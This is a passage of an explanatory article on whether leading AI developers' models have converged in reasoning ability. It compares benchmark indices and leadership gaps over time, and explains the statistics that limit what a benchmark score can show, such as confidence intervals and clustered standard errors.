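# Whether leading language models from different developers have converged in reasoning ability, and when a benchmark difference is too small to mean anything

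## What it means to say that models have converged

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. The most capable models at a given date are called frontier models, and today's can write software, solve mathematical problems and answer specialist questions in science. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others build them. Developers and outside testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Frontier models often get nearly equal scores on reasoning benchmarks, and many reports conclude that they have converged.

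In a typical case from September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, reported a tie at the top of its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on ten benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53, and the next two models, both from Anthropic, scored 51 and 50. On an earlier version of the index, though, Astra performed about as well as its predecessor, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks*.

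The two scores of 53 mean only that the models' weighted averages came out at the same whole number on this mix of tests, with both models at their highest reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model may think before it answers. Astra used about 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of output per task to reach its score, while Fable 5.1 used about 78,000. The index is also not mainly a test of reasoning in the narrow sense. Artificial Analysis gives its "Scientific Reasoning" category 20% of the weight, and the rest goes to office work, coding and general tasks.

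A different index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), did not show a tie. The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, places models that have taken different benchmarks on one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Astra at 169 and Fable 5.1 at 166 in October. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. A three-point gap is therefore small.

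### Four claims under one word

"Converged" can mean that the leading models' scores are close today. It can also mean that the gap between them has been shrinking, that trailing developers reach the leader's level sooner than they used to, or that the models are good and bad at the same things. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that scores are close today, a tester has to give the models the same tests under the same conditions and state how far off each score might be. Someone also has to decide, before seeing the results, how small a difference is too small to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Elo ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, as the basis for its section on convergence at the frontier. Only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. In March 2026 the best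 models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were rated 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. Under the usual Elo formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53 votes in 100, which most people would call close. But the votes record which answer people preferred, which is at best an indirect measure of reasoning.

Showing that a gap has shrunk requires the same measure at several dates. Stanford HAI reports that the scores of the top four models on Arena spanned fewer than 25 points in March 2026, down from about 97 a year earlier. But comparing only two dates can mislead. The same chapter reports that the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed model by 174 points in May 2023, 7 in August 2024 and 49 in March 2026. Because the gap narrowed and then widened, the choice of dates can determine whether the models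 appear to have converged or diverged.

The measure must also mean the same thing over time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to judge all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. Epoch AI notes that when scores approach 0% or 100%, models of quite different capability score similarly. The gap on an aging test will therefore tend to close even if the models have not become more alike. Epoch AI built the ECI partly to avoid this problem.

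Whether followers are catching up sooner is measured in months rather than points. The usual method is to take a follower's score today and find when the leaders first reached it. Mantell and Stewart give an example from cybersecurity. In October 2026, the best open-weight model scored 160 on a version of the ECI for that field, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162), so it was six to seven months behind. Showing a trend requires a series of such lags. The lag can also change while the gap in points stays the same. If the leader gains 10 points a year and the follower trails by 5 points, the lag is six months. If both then improve twice as fast and the gap stays at 5 points, the lag falls to three months.

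Whether models appear to converge also depends on the choice of tests. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, measured the lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it had been shrinking since mid-2024. Half in jest, he extended the trend line until the lag reached zero, which gave the date in the title. When he repeated the exercise on 18 of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months for the whole period. Straight lines on a company blog are weak evidence for any forecast, but the method and the tester were the same both times, so the difference in results must come from which tests were included.

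Total scores cannot show whether models are good and bad at the same things. Two models that each answer 70% of a test correctly might miss exactly the same questions, or they might miss entirely different ones and so differ on 60% of the test. Telling these cases apart requires results by subject or, better, by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, expects question scores to correlate even between unrelated models. A claim that models share strengths and weaknesses therefore needs more agreement than unrelated models would show.

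The published breakdown suggests that the two models at 53 differ. Artificial Analysis says the totals "reflect different strengths". Fable 5.1 did better on a test of long office projects and one of scientific programming, while Astra did better on tests of command-line work and business software. Astra led the command-line test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, by 59.1% to 52.0%, but that is a difference of fewer than five of the test's 66 tasks. Its lead on the business-software test is much harder to attribute to luck, because Astra completed 41.6% of the 657 tasks without a fault and Fable 5.1 completed 32.1%, a difference of about 62 tasks.

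### What a reasoning benchmark contains

Three benchmarks come up again and again in arguments about convergence.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong high school students. The Mathematical Association of America describes it as a three-hour paper of 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026* combines the year's two papers into a test of 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. A program compares the model's number with the correct one, so grading needs no judgment, and a blind guess is almost never right. The best models now answer nearly every problem correctly. In April 2026, a Google model led Vals AI's *AIME* with 98.13%, and models from OpenAI and Meta were tied behind it at 96.88%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

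GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, taken from a larger set called GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). On the larger set, experts with doctorates reach 65% and skilled non-experts 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* explains that a question was selected only if the experts who checked it got it right and at most one of three non-experts did. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, estimate the uncertainty, and pick the only option that clearly exceeds it. In the September 2026 results, the leading model scored 95.45% (189 questions) and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 93.43% (185 questions), with eight places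 on the leaderboard between them.

FrontierMath is much harder. It has 338 original problems. A typical one would take a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take days. The 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate level to what an advanced graduate student might explore, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the 43 problems in Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The model can run code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program whose output the grader checks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 review addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Older scores therefore partly reflect faulty questions. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it. OpenAI's Astra model had scored 98% on Tier 4 by the time the company announced it in *GPT-6 Astra*.

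All three tests grade only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. They also cover only mathematics and science, and "reasoning" includes much more. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models and sorted them into seven types, including commonsense and logical reasoning, reading comprehension, programming, and reasoning about images. A model that improved on one benchmark generally improved on others of the same type, so a mathematics test does measure something broader than performance on its own questions. But scores often fell again on a new, harder benchmark in the same area, and Deveci and Ataman conclude that benchmarks give "only a partial view of model reasoning". They also found that the three developers often reported different tests, so few results can be compared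 directly.

### Why a score is an estimate

A benchmark score is the number of questions a model answered correctly, for example 185. Claims about reasoning ability go beyond those questions, so when used to support them, the score is an estimate that could have come out differently for two reasons.

One source of error is that the test could have contained other questions. The AIME, for example, has 30 new problems each year, and one year's set may happen to be easier for a given model. Miller proposes treating the questions of any benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool, and estimating the model's average score over the whole pool. This is an idealization, since experts wrote the GPQA Diamond questions and a selection rule filtered them, so they are not a random sample. Anyone who wants to say that two models reason equally well still needs to account for this source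 of error, though a reader who cares only about those 198 questions can ignore it.

The other reason is that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. A run is one complete pass through a benchmark. The random choices in a run depend on a number called the seed, so changing the seed can change the answers.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test four times, with a different seed each time, and gets 80, 78, 83 and 79 right. Its pass@1, the share of questions it answers correctly on a single attempt, averages 80% over the four runs. Published scores are often averages of this kind. The top result in Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* is 99.0%, which no single run could produce because the test has 30 questions, and 29 right answers make 96.7% while 30 make 100%.

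The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. For a single run with 80 right answers out of 100, it is about 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side, here from about 72% to 88%. The 95% means that if many testers each drew 100 fresh questions from the same pool and built an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the model's true average. Some charts use narrower error bars, such as Epoch AI's, which extend one standard error to either side.

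The four runs in the example lie within 5 points of each other, but that range reflects only the model's own randomness, which is just part of the margin of error. All four runs used the same 100 questions, and more runs would not show how the model would do on others. In an example that Miller works through, even unlimited runs would cut the standard error by only about 42%, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

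The same distinction applies to the two scores of 53. A commenter on Hacker News quoted Artificial Analysis as estimating a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for its index, based on more than ten repeats of every test with certain models. These repeats show how much a score of 53 would vary if the company ran the same tests again, but not how much it would vary with 66 other command-line tasks.

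## How close the leading models have been, generation by generation

The ECI puts old and new models on one scale, so it can be used to track the gap between developers over several years. The table below uses scores that Epoch AI published with an analysis of how fast the frontier moves, in a version of the data that runs to August 2026. It gives the highest-scoring model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each released by the end of the quarter. It leaves out OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use extra computing power on every question, but includes Google's "Pro" models, which are its standard ones.

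The last two columns show how far the leading company was ahead of the other two. They come from the unrounded scores, so they can differ by 0.1 from the gaps between the rounded scores.

| End of | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Lead over second place | Lead over third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | GPT-4o: 128.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (May): 127.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
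| September 2024 | o1-mini: 136.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 130.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (September): 132.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| December 2024 | o1: 142.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October): 134.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 135.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| March 2025 | o1: 142.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 141.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March): 144.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| June 2025 | o3: 147.1 | Claude Opus 4: 143.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June): 145.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
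| September 2025 | GPT-5: 150.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 146.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June): 145.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2: 153.3 | Claude Opus 4.5: 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro: 153.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4: 156.5 | Claude Opus 4.6: 155.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 154.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5: 158.7 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 154.6 | 3.8 | 7.9 |

The gap between first and third place has risen and fallen rather than shrinking steadily. It roughly tripled in the second half of 2024, fell back within three months, and stayed near four points for most of 2025. It reached its low of 1.9 points in March 2026, then rose to 7.9 in June. A straight line fitted to the first eight rows falls by 0.4 points a quarter, which an analyst writing in April 2026 could have reported as convergence. Adding the June 2026 row makes the line almost flat.

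Individual releases explain most of these swings. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the end of that year, the best Anthropic and Google models were not yet reasoning models. By the end of March 2025 both companies had reasoning models, and OpenAI's lead was gone. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's best score rose by 7.5 points, while Google released nothing that scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

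In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still growing, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist says that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, so each company pulled ahead after its own speedup. The table fits this account. Anthropic's best score rose by 20 points in the 18 months to December 2025, or about 13 a year, and then by 12.5 points in the next six months, or 25 a year. Six months is a short period to judge a trend by, but if the account is right, the gap can open and close even between companies that end up improving at the same rate.

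### What changes if the "Pro" versions count

Counting OpenAI's Pro versions throughout raises its score in four rows: to 147.5 in June 2025, 155.1 in December 2025, 158.6 in March 2026 and 161.7 in June 2026. This widens OpenAI's lead over second place in March 2026 from 1.5 points to 3.6, and narrows Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in June 2026 from 3.8 points to 0.8. The gap between the top two companies therefore shrank between March and June if the Pro versions are counted, but grew if they are not.

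Mixing the two rules is an easy mistake. A table with the standard GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in June would show the gap shrinking from 1.5 points to 0.8, partly because the June figure is for a Pro version and the March figure is not. Either rule is defensible if applied consistently. The Pro versions are the best models OpenAI sells, but they get extra computing power, and Epoch AI's list has no comparable versions from Anthropic or Google. Under either rule, Google was 7.9 points behind in June.

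The order of models that are a point or two apart also depends on when Epoch AI calculated the index. Epoch AI refits the index to all the data as new results come in, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. In an older version, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, which would have put Google first at the end of March 2026 instead of third, as in the table above. Another earlier version had GPT-5.5 Pro just ahead of Claude Fable 5, by 161.3 to 161.0, but their order is reversed in the later data. The 90% intervals for these models in the later data extend roughly two to three points to either side. A one-point difference on this index is therefore too small to show which company was ahead, but Google's eight-point deficit in June 2026 is too large for such revisions to explain.

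### What the gaps are worth in time

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, or about one point every 26 days. At that rate, the 1.9-point spread in March 2026 equals seven weeks of progress, and the 7.9-point spread three months later equals almost seven months.

How many months a spread in points represents depends on the pace of progress at the time. Models without the reasoning feature advanced by only 6 points a year. At that pace, the 2.8-point spread of June 2024 represented more than five months, while the same spread in March 2025, when progress was faster, represented about two and a half. But an earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the speedup in April 2024, with about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after. On those figures, the June 2024 spread also represented little more than two months. Near a change of pace, the figure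 in months is only as reliable as the estimate of when the pace changed.

The pace also reflects the kind of tests in the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear speedup in three of four measures of AI capability, including the ECI. All three lean toward programming and mathematics, which are convenient for training because programs can check the answers automatically. The fourth measure, which uses tasks that allow a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, showed no speedup. A three-month lead on the ECI therefore means three months of progress on the index's mix of tests, and it could correspond to more or less time in work that developers train for less.

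### September to November 2026

Scores after August come from Epoch AI's announcements and are not strictly comparable with those in the table. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at release, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's previous model. By late October, Astra's score had risen to 169 and Fable 5.1's to 166, revisions at least as large as the original two-point gap between them.

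At that point three companies were close together again. Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with Astra for first place at 169, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166. Google had not been so close to the frontier since February. Its early September release, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 157.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. It scored 174 on the ECI, five points above the old record, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. At a rate of 14 points a year, a five-point lead equals more than four months of progress. But by November 17 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) described the two as the top models on the ECI.

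A lead equivalent to four months of progress had thus lasted about a week. The conversion from points to months is based on the frontier's past pace, so it does not predict when a competitor will catch up. The competitor may already have its next model nearly ready. The pace may also have changed. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for earlier reasoning models, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. If the frontier is now moving faster, five points represent less than four months of progress.

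### How long leaders stay ahead

GPT-4 topped the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, o1 had the next-longest lead, a little over three months, from December 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025. From then until June 2026, no model led for much more than two months.

A company can break its own record, so short-lived records don't necessarily mean close competition. According to the release dates in Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI held first place for all but 39 of the 635 days between the release of o1-mini on September 12, 2024, and that of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Google led on those 39 days, in one stretch of 16 days and another of 23. Leaving out the Pro versions does not change this count. The older data, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher, would give Google two more weeks. For most of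 this period, then, the small gaps in the table were gaps behind OpenAI.

The time competitors take to match the leader's score is more informative about convergence. Anthropic matched GPT-4 after eleven and a half months, with Claude 3 Opus, and Google after fourteen, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. (Google may have matched it sooner with Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger model from February 2024 that is missing from the list.) Google matched o1 in less than three and a half months, and Anthropic in five. Both took about three and a half months to match GPT-5, if we count Claude Opus 4.5, which fell 0.03 points short. After GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, Anthropic passed it within seven weeks, while Google took almost six months, until the public release of Gemini 4 Argon.

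Competitors now catch up much faster than they did in the GPT-4 era. Most of that speedup had happened by early 2025. Since then, the catch-up time has ranged from under two months to almost six, with no clear trend.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Since January 2026, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 ECI points and four months, according to Epoch AI. These two figures do not fit the pace of 14 points a year, at which gaining 8 points would take almost seven months.

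On a graph of scores over time, the gap in points is the vertical distance from the best open-weight model up to the best closed one on the same day. The lag in months is the horizontal distance back to the day when a closed model first scored as high as today's best open-weight model. The frontier is more like a staircase than a straight line, so dividing the gap by the pace of improvement doesn't reliably give the lag. The frontier stays flat until a release lifts it, often well past the score of today's best open-weight model.

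For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scores 151.0 in the data behind the table. The best closed model on that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, was about 7.5 points ahead. At the 14-point pace, that gap would equal a lag of six and a half months. But the first closed model to reach 151.0 was Gemini 3 Pro, released only five months before Kimi K2.6. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1, and the two points above 151.0 count toward the vertical gap but not toward the lag.

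Over the relevant period, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier also rose faster than 14 points a year. It gained 11.7 points, a pace of 16 or 17 a year. At that pace, it takes a little over four months to rise six points, which is the eight-point gap less two points for the overshoot. This estimate is based on a few releases and is not Epoch AI's own calculation, but it shows that the two averages can both be right.

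Epoch AI also compares the eight points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, so the comparison shows how large the gap is but not how long the lag is. The true gap may be larger than eight points. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would raise their scores more than their general ability.

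### Arena ratings and the AI Index

Stanford HAI's claim that the frontier has converged rests on Arena's Elo ratings, and so on votes, not on test scores. The Elo formula turns a rating difference *d* into the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In March 2026, Anthropic in first place led OpenAI in fourth by 22 points, so the first-place model could expect to win about 53% of votes against the fourth-place model (1/(1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 0.532). A year earlier, the gap between first and fourth place was about 97 points, which corresponds to 64% of votes. The gap in voter preference therefore narrowed substantially.

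The AI Index also reports that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%, which is a 39-point difference divided by a rating of about 1,464. This percentage is meaningless because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the lead to 1.6% without changing any predicted vote. The 39-point difference does correspond to an expected 56 votes in 100 for the American model against the Chinese one. Percentages of ECI scores are also meaningless, because Epoch AI set that scale by assigning round numbers to two models.

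Two models can also receive nearly equal votes despite a large difference in reasoning ability. Suppose 5% of the questions on Arena require hard reasoning, the stronger model wins 90% of the votes on those, and the two models split the rest evenly. The stronger model then wins 52% of all votes, a lead of only 14 Elo points. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two answers to a hard question is correct, which would shrink the lead further.

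In March 2026 the two scales ranked the companies differently. OpenAI had the lowest Arena rating of the four companies but was first in the ECI table. xAI was second on Arena, but its best model on the ECI at the time, Grok 4.20, scored 152.1, 4.4 points behind GPT-5.4. The Arena ratings are evidence that people like the answers of these companies' models about equally well, but only weak evidence that the models reason equally well.

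### The case for convergence and the case against it

The best argument for convergence is how much the gaps have narrowed since 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI's GPT-4 led Anthropic's best model by about 5 ECI points and Google's by about 9. Progress was slower then, at 6 to 8 points a year, so Google was more than a year behind. In October 2026 the three companies were within three points of each other, or less than three months of progress. Reasoning models, a major new technique, had put OpenAI more than seven points ahead in December 2024, but Google was in front only three months later.

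Different tests had different leaders in the space of a month, which also supports convergence. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on a revised version of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*). In early November, Claude Fable 5.2 set the ECI record. At the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). A company clearly ahead in everything would not lose first place so easily. Some of the turnover comes from release dates, though, since neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra was out when Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead.

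The apparent convergence depends on which companies one includes. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was one ECI point behind the leader. Nine months later its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, was more than eleven points behind. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in July 2025, but a year later Grok 4.5 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 8.6. A group of leading developers chosen in July 2025 would have included xAI and would have spread out over the following year. A test for convergence has to name the companies at the start and keep them in the comparison when they fall behind, because picking companies that are close together today guarantees a small gap.

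Small gaps can also be real. In November 2026 Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the ECI so that it can compare models directly (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). With the new method, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99%, although only about three points separate them. The probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which had the same rounded score as Astra in October, is 72%. Three points is about as much as the frontier gains in eleven weeks, a difference that may be negligible to someone choosing a writing assistant but important to a company that uses its models to build the next ones.

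Similar overall scores do not make models interchangeable. Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the ECI overall. When Lee split the ECI by subject, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering, one of the fields that customers pay for most. Kan and colleagues describe the same weakness in Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on their benchmark overall but was "bad at software engineering".

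## How the number of questions limits what a score can show

A year's AIME has only 30 problems, Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 43, and GPQA Diamond has 198. With so few questions, a model's score can change noticeably depending on which ones were chosen. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool, which makes it possible to calculate how much the score could vary.

### The standard error of a score

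Suppose a model gets a score *s* on each of *n* questions, and its benchmark score is the average. If the questions are independent draws from the pool, Miller gives the standard error of that average as

SE = √(Var(*s*) / *n*)

Here Var(*s*), the variance, is the average squared distance between the question scores and their mean.

When every answer is simply right or wrong, the variance depends only on the share *p* of right answers. A right answer scores 1, which is 1 − *p* above the mean, and a wrong answer scores 0, which is *p* below it. Averaging the squares of these distances gives *p*(1 − *p*), so the formula becomes

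SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a model that scores 90%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, so the standard error is about 5.5 percentage points on 30 questions, 2.1 on 198 and 0.9 on 1,000. For a single run, these figures include the randomness in the model's answers. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. At a 90% score, a standard error of one point would take 900 questions, which is as many as the AIME produces in 30 years.

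The short formula works only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. If a test gives partial credit, or averages each question's score over several runs, the scores are less spread out and the first formula applies. Miller points out that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the short formula throughout, which made the intervals too wide on tests with partial credit.

### Scores near 100%

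The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. For a model that gets 27 of 30 questions right, it runs from 79.3% to 100.7%, although no model can score above 100%. For a model that gets all 30 right, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the interval shrinks to just 100%, even though 30 correct answers can't prove that the model never makes a mistake.

On any test of 14 or more questions, the upper limit exceeds 100% whenever a model misses one, two or three questions. The excess is tiny on a long test, but on a 30-question test the formula fails for every score of 90% or higher, the range where the best models now score.

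The trouble comes from estimating the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. For each possible true average (the model's average over the whole pool), it uses the standard error that a model with that average would have. It includes every true average that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed score. A model with a true average of 74.4%, for example, has a standard error of 8.0 points on 30 questions, so a score of 90% is just within reach. At the other end, a true average of 96.5% has a standard error of 3.3 points, and 90% is again just within reach. The Wilson interval for 27 of 30 is therefore about 74% to 97%. In general, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

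(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses the exact probability of each possible number of right answers. A model with true average *q* gets 30 of 30 with probability *q*³⁰. This probability is 2.5% when *q* is about 88%, which is the interval's lower limit for a perfect score. A perfect AIME score is therefore compatible with a model that would miss about one such problem in nine.

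| Right answers | Score | Standard error (points) | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 90.0% | 5.5 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| 30 of 30 | 100.0% | 0.0 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 178 of 198 | 89.9% | 2.1 | 85.7% to 94.1% | 84.9% to 93.4% |
| 189 of 198 | 95.5% | 1.5 | 92.6% to 98.4% | 91.6% to 97.6% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 | 88.1% to 91.9% | 88.0% to 91.7% |

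Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* against using the usual confidence interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. That interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve. Each question counts as one draw, so a small test may not have enough questions for the theorem to apply.

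They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results for each test length: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. The Wilson interval came close to its target rate even on short tests, as did a Bayesian interval calculated by first assuming that all accuracies are equally likely. The exact interval tended to be wider than necessary.

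The simulation's 7.5% miss rate, compared with the intended 5%, is an average over all levels of accuracy. Frontier models are at the top of the range, where the usual interval misses more often. A model with a true average of 95% on a 30-question test gets every question right about 21% of the time, and each time the usual interval shrinks to 100% and misses the true value. Over all possible results, the usual "95%" interval contains the true average only 78% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 94% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found the same failures in real results, including models' first attempts at the 15 problems of a 2025 AIME paper.

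The choice of formula matters much less for longer tests. At 198 questions, the two methods in the table differ by less than a point. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no cut-off for test length, because the better methods are as easy to use and do no worse on large tests.

No formula can make up for too few questions, though. The Wilson interval for the highest GPQA Diamond score, 189 of 198, is six points wide, about three times the top model's lead over Claude Fable 5.1. Testing whether one model is better than the other takes a separate calculation, because both answered the same questions. On a 30-question test, the interval for a score of 90% is 22 points wide, so two models that tie at 90% could still differ greatly in ability.

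### Questions that come in groups

All of these intervals assume that the questions are independent. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, lists this as a limitation of both the Wilson and the exact interval (Chandrahas, 2026). Many benchmarks break the assumption. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, so a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to miss more than one. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, consists of the same 250 problems in ten languages.

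Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In the extreme case, a test has 100 questions in ten groups of ten, and a model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong. The test then amounts to ten independent questions, and the standard error of a 90% score is 9.5 percentage points instead of 3.

Real tests fall between this case and full independence. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for such tests, adds a term for the questions that share a group:

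SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*))

In this formula, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions *i* and *j* in the same group. If a model scores above its average on both questions, or below it on both, the product is positive and the standard error grows. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products tend to cancel and the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

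Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio, which is how many independent questions would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
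| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is only about a third as large. This is because DROP has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has three or four, and scores on questions about the same passage are also more alike in DROP.

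A standard result from survey sampling is that if every group has *m* questions and scores in the same group have correlation *ρ*, grouping multiplies the variance of the overall score by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of a mathematics problem from one template by changing details. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so a second variant of the same problem added little information.

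The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. The typical correlation there was only about 0.03, but even a small correlation can raise the standard error substantially when each group is large. With about 42 tasks per project, the formula gives a standard error for generalizing to other projects that is roughly one and a half times the ordinary one.

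Clustered methods also need a reasonable number of groups. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from only two projects and built 95% intervals by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the full-test score 53% of the time. With one project they never did, because a single project cannot show how projects differ. Qiu then estimated the correlation from other systems' published results and widened the intervals accordingly, which brought coverage back to about 95%.

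### Is a benchmark a sample at all?

The larger pool of questions is imaginary. Everyone who runs GPQA Diamond uses the same 198 questions every time. One could therefore object that the choice of questions causes no sampling error, and the only uncertainty comes from randomness in a model's answers.

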